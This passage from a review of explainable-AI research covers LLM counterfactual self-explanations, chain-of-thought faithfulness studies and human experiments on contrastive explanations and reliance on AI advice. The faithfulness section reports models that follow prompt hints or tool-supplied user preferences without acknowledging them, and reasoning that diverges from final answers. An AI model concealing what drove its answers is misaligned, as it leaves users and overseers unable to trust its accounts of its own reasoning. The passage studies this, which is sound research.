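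A model can also explain a decision by editing the input in a way it predicts will change that decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The model classified a text, made a minimal edit that should reverse its answer, and classified the edited text. The explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed.

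Ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters took part. Averaged over three prompts, the largest models succeeded far more often than the smallest:

| Task | Llama, 1B to 70B | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% to 89% | 12% to 87% |
| Sentence pairs | 20% to 89% | 51% to 94% |

Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Larger models also changed more of the words that people had marked as important.

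One prompt told the model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. The resulting edits were usually smaller and agreed better with people's markings, but they weren't consistently more faithful. The success rate rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine, including all six with the three largest Qwen models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits made to marked words rose from 43% to 60% while the success rate fell from 92% to 82%, so a reader would probably have found the less faithful explanations more convincing.

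The success rate may overstate how well large models can predict their own decisions. Changing "dull" to "gripping" should reverse any competent classifier's decision, so a model can succeed by using general features of positive reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether another model's edits would have worked equally well, a comparison Mayne and colleagues made for written explanations.

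### Whether reasoning mentions what influenced it

Suppose a bank's model would refuse a loan application, but approves it when someone adds a note saying that the branch manager favours approval. If the model's reasoning discusses only income and debt, it leaves out the reason for the change. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often fail to mention hints in the prompt that changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

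Later results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

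An applicant who receives only a model's final answer may also never learn about an influence that the reasoning mentions. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used the same questions and models, found that the reasoning and the final answer diverged in 55.4% of cases where a hint had influenced the model. The rate ranged from about 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

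A model can also mention an influence without admitting that it followed it. For example, it can note that the manager favours approval and then argue for approval as if it had reached that view independently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only reasoning that stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preferences. The study tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees. The user's political or ethical leanings appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. Some texts stated the leaning directly, while in others, such as a series of emails, the model had to infer it.

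All 15 models were less likely to admit following the user's preference when it came from a tool than when it came from a user message, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models were also less likely to admit it when they had to infer the preference. To limit the number of answers that matched the preference by chance, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position when it had no information about the user.

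Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in unadmitted influence between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unadmitted influence from user messages increased. The gap matters for models that work as agents because they get much of their information from files, emails and search results.

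A model's explanation of its answer may also omit text in its reasoning that changed the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers, and then asked the models about it. Most models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Qwen3-235B mentioned it about 71% of the time when it was plausible, but only 18% when it was extreme.

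Hints may be an unusually hard test, because a model can follow one without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that has to write out a long repayment calculation to get the right total is likely to reveal the numbers it used. A model that can approve a loan by agreeing with the manager doesn't need to write out its reasoning, nor does it need anything it writes after its answer has settled.

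## Experiments on whether contrastive explanations help people

Only experiments with people can show whether a faithful explanation also helps them. Psychology offers a reason to expect that contrastive explanations would. A student who fails an exam may think "I would have passed if I had socialised less", which identifies a cause and suggests what to do differently next time. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) argues that people's causal explanations depend on imagining such alternatives. Developers have mostly assumed that the same holds for explanations of AI decisions. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method had evaluated it with users.

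Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran an influential early test in 2009. More than 200 participants saw examples of a simple system's inputs and outputs, with different kinds of explanation, and were then tested on how the system worked. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did improved understanding and trust. Participants who instead learned why it had not behaved in some other way understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. This suggested that people may not learn more from contrastive explanations, even if they find them natural in conversation.

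Later experiments produced conflicting results, partly because "help" can mean that people like an explanation, understand the model better, make better decisions when they have the explanation, or learn to make good decisions without it.

### Learning to decide without the AI

A doctor who follows an AI's recommendations may make good decisions for years without becoming more skilled. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether contrastive explanations would teach people skills they could later use on their own.

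Participants read about fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates. A one-sided explanation listed every way pilates suited her. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It left out what the two exercises have in common.

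Buçinca and colleagues predicted the foil, resistance training, with a model of how laypeople choose:

1. They collected crowd workers' unaided choices for a series of fictional people.
2. They scored how well each exercise matched each person's fitness, goals and preferences.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict which of two exercises a layperson would pick. Its weights show how much each kind of match matters to laypeople.
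4. For a new person, they took the exercise with the highest score under these weights, leaving out the one the AI recommended.

A second set of weights, trained on an expert's choices, determined the correct answers. Suppose resistance training scores 1 for muscle and 0 for flexibility, while pilates scores 0.5 and 1. If laypeople's weights are 3 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, resistance training wins 3 to 2.5. If the expert gives both a weight of 1, pilates wins 1.5 to 1. With the expert's weights, pilates is 1 ahead on flexibility and 0.5 behind on muscle. GPT-4 put such differences into words to produce the explanations.

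The experiment had 628 participants after exclusions, each in one of five groups. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The table gives the scores on the last five, adjusted for the scores on the first five.

| Help with the 14 questions | Foil | Later score without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | None | 39% |
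| Contrastive explanation | A random exercise | 41% |
| Contrastive explanation, given after the participant chose | The participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | The predicted human choice | 47% |

Predicted foils led to scores 8 percentage points higher than one-sided explanations did, or 0.4 more correct answers per person on a five-question test. The effect size was d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.60. One-sided explanations were not significantly better than no AI.

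The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. Predicted foils did better than random ones, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was reasonable for most of the fictional people. Using a participant's own choice as the foil led to no more learning than using a predicted one, although a participant's own choice should be the ideal foil. This may be partly because participants who agreed with the AI had no foil and received a one-sided explanation.

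Contrastive explanations did not improve the decisions people made with the AI's help. Accuracy was 56% with predicted foils and 58% with one-sided explanations, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups followed it 58% of the time. The design may explain this, because whenever the AI recommended a poor exercise, the foil was even worse, which made the recommendation look good by comparison.

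The result concerns what people learned about exercise, not about a model. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and the explanations gave facts that would have been as useful in a textbook. They tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had improved.

### Single counterfactuals and intervals

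Röber and colleagues tested whether explanations help people understand a model and rely on it. Their model predicted house prices in the Netherlands from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. An ordinary counterfactual describes one changed house, such as one with a living area of 110 square metres, for which the model would predict €50,000 less. An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead, such as 105 to 115 square metres. In the experiment, each range covered 10% of the feature's full range. Ranges might help people understand the model better, because a single point does not show whether nearby values would have the same effect.

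The 236 participants, recruited online, received either no explanation, SHAP feature scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The paper's abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that everyone tried all four conditions, but the methods section explains that each person had only one. The experiment had three stages:

- For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
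- For another 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They received the answers and any explanation afterwards.
- For the last 30, they chose whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

In the first stage, people made smaller errors with each of the three types of explanation than with no explanation, but the difference was statistically significant only for intervals. The next table gives these differences in standard deviations of a rescaled error measure.

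| Explanation | Difference in error from no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP feature scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | Below 0.05 |

Röber and colleagues' data support the claim that intervals were better than no explanation, but not their conclusion that intervals are better than the other types of explanation. The gap between intervals and single counterfactuals was 0.041, and none of the differences between types of explanation was significant.

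In the second stage, none of the explanations helped people predict the model's output or the true price. The improvement in the first stage may therefore not have come from understanding the model. Participants in that stage could see the model's prediction, which was usually more accurate than their own, so moving their estimate closer to it would usually have reduced their error even if they learned nothing about how the model worked.

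The third stage fits this interpretation. People who had received intervals chose the model significantly more often than people who had received no explanation, while the other two groups did not. The estimated effect is 3.99 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of choosing the model by about 54 when comparing people with the same underlying tendency to choose it. It does not describe the difference between the groups' averages. When three of the ten features were hidden, there was no significant effect, and every group chose the model more than half the time.

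Relying more on the model mostly helped people here because their own estimates tended to be worse. The model's quality was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would also lead people to rely on a bad model. The task was long, with participants assessing 70 houses for £1.50, and some may have given little attention to the explanations.

### A foil that shortens the answer

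Contrastive explanations can also give people less to read. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil to filter an agent's reasons. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences arranged in a tree, so people can inspect its reasons, unlike those of a black-box model.

In one example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen if it has its own staff card or a colleague's, go to Ann's office if Ann is there, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

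- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in the office.
- It would rather use its own card than a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program keeps only two of the explanation's six parts, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. In the spirit of Lipton's Difference Condition, it drops the other four, which would be equally true if the agent had borrowed a card. Winikoff also tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanations hardly grew.

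Winikoff tested whether people benefit from shorter explanations. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for each scenario. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, after excluding 57 who had failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently.

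People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. They preferred the contrastive version when the robot mixed ingredients by hand because it had no mixer. The full version added only the robot's obvious goals of making pancake mix and pancakes.

Participants preferred the full explanation when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula", since the foil was tossing the pancake in the air. It left out that the first side was ready, which someone would need to know if they wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff suggests that people disliked the answer because the program had assumed the wrong foil.

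The same problem probably affected a scenario in which the drone flew towards a charging station. The program's foil was charging the battery, so it answered that the drone was not yet at the station. It did not mention that the battery was low, because that was a reason for both flying to the station and charging. A reader was more likely to wonder why the drone had left a first responder waiting.

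Despite the mixed preferences, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were significant, but neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation.

In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred full explanations to contrastive ones. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence.

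The experiment measured whether people felt they understood, without testing whether they actually did. Even then, contrastive explanations did better than full ones in only one of six scenarios, with a p-value of 0.04. If the six tests were independent and the type of explanation made no difference, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The systems also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in a system that makes mistakes.

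### Acting on a refusal

An explanation is useful to a rejected applicant if it leads to a better next application. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this with internship applications in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose applications an algorithm had rejected. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

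Some letters contained a counterfactual, which recommended specific changes, and others reason codes, which list the features that most affected the decision. The algorithm had no information about the course timetable. The recommended courses fitted the timetable well in some cases, but in others a different set would have been quicker.

Counterfactuals did not lead to more successful applications than reason codes did. When the recommended courses did not fit the timetable, students whose counsellors had read counterfactuals were accepted later. Judging by participants' comments, this may be because most of those who received a counterfactual focused on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered both success and speed.

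A bank could create the same problem if it wrote to tell an applicant to earn €10,000 more, not knowing that the applicant has children to look after and cannot work longer hours. If the letter had listed income and credit use as the main reasons for its decision, the applicant might have thought of using less credit.

Two more experiments tested alternatives to reason codes. Adding the size of each feature's influence made no significant difference. Giving two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than giving reason codes, but students were still accepted later when the recommendations clashed with the timetable. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

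The counterfactual an algorithm selects may not be the one an applicant would prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study that 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual closest to the original input in only 64% of cases. The paper then studied 41 people facing realistic credit applications and developed a model of how they chose, which predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from about 200 people and found that satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to produce the promised outcome.

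### Why the results conflict

Counterfactual explanations get their best results when researchers measure whether people like them. In *GANterfactual* (2022), people without medical training saw how a medical image would have to change for an AI to reach a different decision. They found these altered images significantly more satisfying than maps of the pixels that had influenced the AI. Such maps show where the important parts of an image are, but the viewer has to work out why they matter.

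People's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that they learned from it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which give the reason for a decision without describing an alternative. People found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. The counterfactuals helped people predict a simple system's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations did.

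The benefit of counterfactual explanations also depends on the task, as *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* shows. Participants saw an AI's decisions, such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, each with a counterfactual or a causal explanation. They then judged new cases without the AI. Participants who had seen counterfactuals were no better at predicting the AI's decisions than those who had seen causal explanations, but they were more accurate when they had to make the decisions themselves.

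Different tests of understanding can give different results. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used three tests of how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants predicted the system's output, worked out what change would produce a different output, or judged whether an output was correct. They were most accurate at judging correctness, partly because that question had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. The questions about changes were the hardest and took nearly two minutes each, with or without an explanation; the other questions took less than a minute.

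*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested counterfactuals that cover a group of similar cases instead of one. Group counterfactuals improved accuracy only slightly more than single counterfactuals. But participants did so well from the start that they had little room to improve, so the task may have been too easy to show a larger benefit.

Explanations seem to help most when they contain information that people can use directly in the task, like the facts about exercise in the study by Buçinca and colleagues. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) reports better decisions with explanations of this kind in a task about detecting illegal fishing. The program in that study answers "why" and "why not" questions by finding the observation that best separates one possible goal from another.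 For example, a turn that is four times as likely if a ship is fishing illegally is stronger evidence than one that is twice as likely. A user can apply that information immediately, whereas someone trying to predict the house-price model had to infer how ten features combine from separate examples.

People also have to read the explanation closely enough to use it. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) varied how accurate participants believed an AI to be. Counterfactual explanations improved performance most among those who believed its accuracy was low, perhaps because they checked the explanations carefully while those who believed it was highly accurate accepted its predictions without much thought.

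## Experiments on what makes people rely on a model appropriately

An explanation, or anything else that leads people to follow a model more often, improves their decisions only if the extra advice they follow is right. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) distinguishes trust enforcement, in which a developer shows users selected information to make them trust a system, from trust empowerment, in which the developer gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Users who get all the information may end up trusting the system less, which is appropriate if it often makes mistakes.

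Raising people's trust in a model may not change how much they rely on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that reliance also depends on time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence, so a confident loan officer may override a model they trust.

### One hundred loan applications

Suppose a bank tests its model on 100 past loans with known outcomes. The model's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. One group of clerks sees only the advice, a second also sees an explanation, and a third also gets a quick way to check the advice. The invented results below are averages per clerk.

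| | Advice only | With explanation | With a way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Right advice overridden | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| All advice followed | 80 | 92 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 | 92 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the clerks override, and over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The explanation raises overall reliance from 80 cases to 92 but lowers the number of correct decisions from 84 to 80. Clerks gain four correct decisions by following more right advice but lose eight by following more wrong advice, so they do no better than the model alone. The way to check also raises reliance, to 84 cases, but it adds eight correct decisions.

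How often people follow a model's advice limits how accurate their decisions can be but doesn't determine how accurate they are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows its advice in seven. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and only four right ones, just four decisions are correct. Someone who picked the seven at random would average 5.8 correct decisions.

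### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They found three approaches. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision, as in the table above. Ten took the appropriateness view, which also considers what people would have decided without the advice. It uses two measures:

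- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the clerks had first judged the 100 loans alone and got 74 right. The model was right on 60 of those 74 and wrong on the other 14. On another 20 loans only the model was right, and on the last six both were wrong. With advice only, the clerks switched to the right answer on 12 of the 20 loans and kept their own right answer on 12 of the 14, so relative AI reliance was 60% and relative self-reliance was 86%. With the explanation, they switched on 16 of the 20 but kept their right answer on only four of the 14, so relative AI reliance rose to 80% and relative self-reliance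 fell to 29%.

The traditional view counts the six cases where both the clerks and the model were wrong as over-reliance, although the clerks would have made the same mistakes without the model. The appropriateness view excludes these cases. The dominance view, which two studies used, includes them and classifies each case by whether the technology helped or harmed the decision.

Raees and Papangelis use two definitions of "over-reliance". In their main text, it means accepting incorrect advice. The formula in their appendix divides the number of correct first decisions that people changed to incorrect ones by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. For the clerks with the explanation, the first definition gives 80% and the second gives 10 out of 34, or 29%. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define over-reliance the same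 way.

Relative reliance can be measured only if people make a decision before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies asked them to. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this first step and that people may cling to their first answer. The most common measure in the review was plain accuracy, which 16 studies used. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so researchers know less about people who ignore good advice.

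### What trust questionnaires miss

Most studies in the review also asked participants to give ratings, such as of how much they trusted the system. Someone can rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational assistant that explained an AI's advice. Explanation interfaces increased users' trust and their sense of understanding, which partly accounted for a rise in over-reliance. People who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when the advice was right, but less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Participants who did better on an objective test of how the features worked made better decisions with the AI.

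Understanding can also improve without any change in trust. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) studies a sales forecasting model that sometimes makes large errors. Its algorithm, MC-BRP, explains an error by giving ranges of feature values that would have produced a reasonable forecast, along with the general trend between each feature and sales. The explanation is contrastive, with the bad forecast as the fact and a reasonable one as the foil.

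The experiment had 75 participants. Those who saw the explanations answered 81.1% of objective questions about them correctly, and reported understanding the model's large errors significantly better than a control group did. They did not trust the model significantly more or support deploying it more. Someone who has just learned why a model fails has no obvious reason to trust it more, so a rise in trust would have been harder to justify, even if a developer who wanted to win users over would have preferred it.

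### Explanations, accuracy figures and confidence scores

Adding an explanation to a model's advice has often failed to improve people's decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people working alone, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Seeing the AI's prediction tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of a person's accuracy. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

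Some explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve decisions compared with showing only the recommendation and a confidence score.

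A developer can instead tell users how accurate the model is overall. In 2019, Lai and Tan compared this with giving explanations, in a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations without the model's predictions helped only slightly. Showing the predictions improved participants' accuracy by more than 20% in relative terms, and adding a statement that the model performed well improved it further. Predictions with explanations led to about the same accuracy as predictions with that statement. The model was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would have improved their accuracy, and the result doesn't show that either kind of information helped them recognise the model's mistakes.

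A clerk who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time has a reason to follow it generally but can't tell which 20 loans out of 100 it got wrong. A confidence score for each case is more useful for this. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should be correct in about 60% of the cases where it reports 60% confidence.

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores on predictions of people's incomes. The scores helped participants adjust their trust to the case but did not improve their decisions. This can happen because knowing when the model's confidence is low helps only people who can do better than the model in those cases. Suppose the model is 60% confident about each of 20 loans and is right about 12 of them. A clerk who judges those loans without the model gains three correct decisions if she would be right about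 15, but loses two if she would be right about only ten.

### Pooled results

Several meta-analyses combine these experiments. Most report a standardised difference, where 0.5 means that one group did half a standard deviation better than the other. They also report I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust, and reported a correlation instead of a standardised difference.

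| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled result (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations or AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations or no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI or person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI or the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
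| Atf and Lewis | Correlation of explainability with trust | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.22) | 78% |

AI advice clearly helps people, but explanations added no detectable benefit in the first meta-analysis. Their effect varies widely between studies. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers three times as many articles. It compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved task performance slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be even smaller. The gains did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples,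 which fits the mixed results for counterfactuals in individual experiments.

The correlation between explainability and trust is also small, at 0.20, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, and "weak" describes it better. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result provides little evidence about reliance.

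Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by an effect size of 0.54.

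Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people are least able to correct an AI on the tasks where it most outperforms them.

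### Learning from past results

A user who finds out after each case whether the AI was right can keep track of its successes and failures. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that only ten included such feedback. They then compared how well people with AI did relative to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

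When people received explanations without feedback, the effect was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. The difference between the two was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered.

This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. A clerk might notice that the model's advice is often wrong when its explanation is based on a short employment history. Without feedback, the same explanation would only make the advice seem better supported.

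The evidence for this is still thin. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis. In the three studies for which they had data on individual decisions, people learned to agree with the better-performing AI only if the task gave them informative signals.

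Short records can also mislead. If a model is right 80% of the time, it could easily be right in as few as 20 or as many as 28 of the 30 cases a user sees. And a model can be right for the wrong reasons, which a record of outcomes won't reveal. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed letting users watch a model's predictions and explanations as it learns, and correct both. If a user marks a word as irrelevant, the software makes copies of the text with that word changed but the label kept, and trains the model on them. The user can then see whether later explanations stop relying on the word.

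### When checking is cheap

In experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so following the AI without checking may be a reasonable choice rather than a failure of attention.

Suppose an online worker earns a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision, and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking always reveals the right answer, it adds an average of 2 cents per decision. A worker who values a minute at 6 cents will not check if it takes a minute. An explanation that cuts the checking time to ten seconds reduces the cost to 1 cent, so checking becomes worthwhile. If the explanation takes a minute to read, checking is still not worthwhile.

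Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by asking 731 participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when it also gave an explanation. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Explanations that were harder to use reduced it less, and people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

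Results for explanations vary so much partly because some explanations make a model's advice easier to check than others do. A person can trace a route through a maze with a finger to see whether it hits a wall. A clerk can't check a loan decision that way using a feature attribution, even if it is entirely faithful to the model, because knowing that debt counted heavily against an applicant doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have repaid. If this is right, a bank would get more from an explanation that pointed to the payslip or bank statement behind a figure, since a clerk could look it up in seconds.

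Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by withholding the AI's advice until they have made a first decision. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

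### What short online tasks leave out

Most of this evidence comes from people with little knowledge of the task and little at stake. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven studies used a simulated AI. The typical study in the papers that Berger and colleagues examined lasted one session of about 30 decisions, without practice or feedback.

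Experts might do better because they know things the model doesn't, which is when confidence scores should help. They might also do worse if they are short of time or know they will have to justify overriding the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, so there is no strong evidence that experts behave differently. But their analysis covered only tasks researchers had chosen to study, and expert work may differ from those tasks in ways that matter more than who takes part.

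One such difference is how often the AI fails. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, about 74% of 30-decision sessions will contain no mistakes. A short study can't show whether a clerk who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row would still notice the next wrong one, whether people lose skills they no longer practise, or how their reliance changes after a serious error. In medicine, where studies more often involve professionals, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of 140 studies still measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

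The tasks are also narrow. Most offer a few fixed answers, one of which is correct, so researchers can count right and wrong advice, as in the loan example. But a language model that drafts a credit report may get one figure wrong and most of the rest right, and the clerk may keep some sentences and rewrite others. Raees and Papangelis note that measures of appropriate reliance on such output are largely undeveloped.

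Differences in method make it harder still to build on earlier results. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations with users. Only 19 used an evaluation framework that another study in the review also used.

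## Evidence from deployed systems, law and surveys

Most participants in the experiments on reliance had little to lose from a wrong decision. When a real lender refuses someone a mortgage, that person may lose the chance to buy a home, and US and EU law give them some right to know why.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

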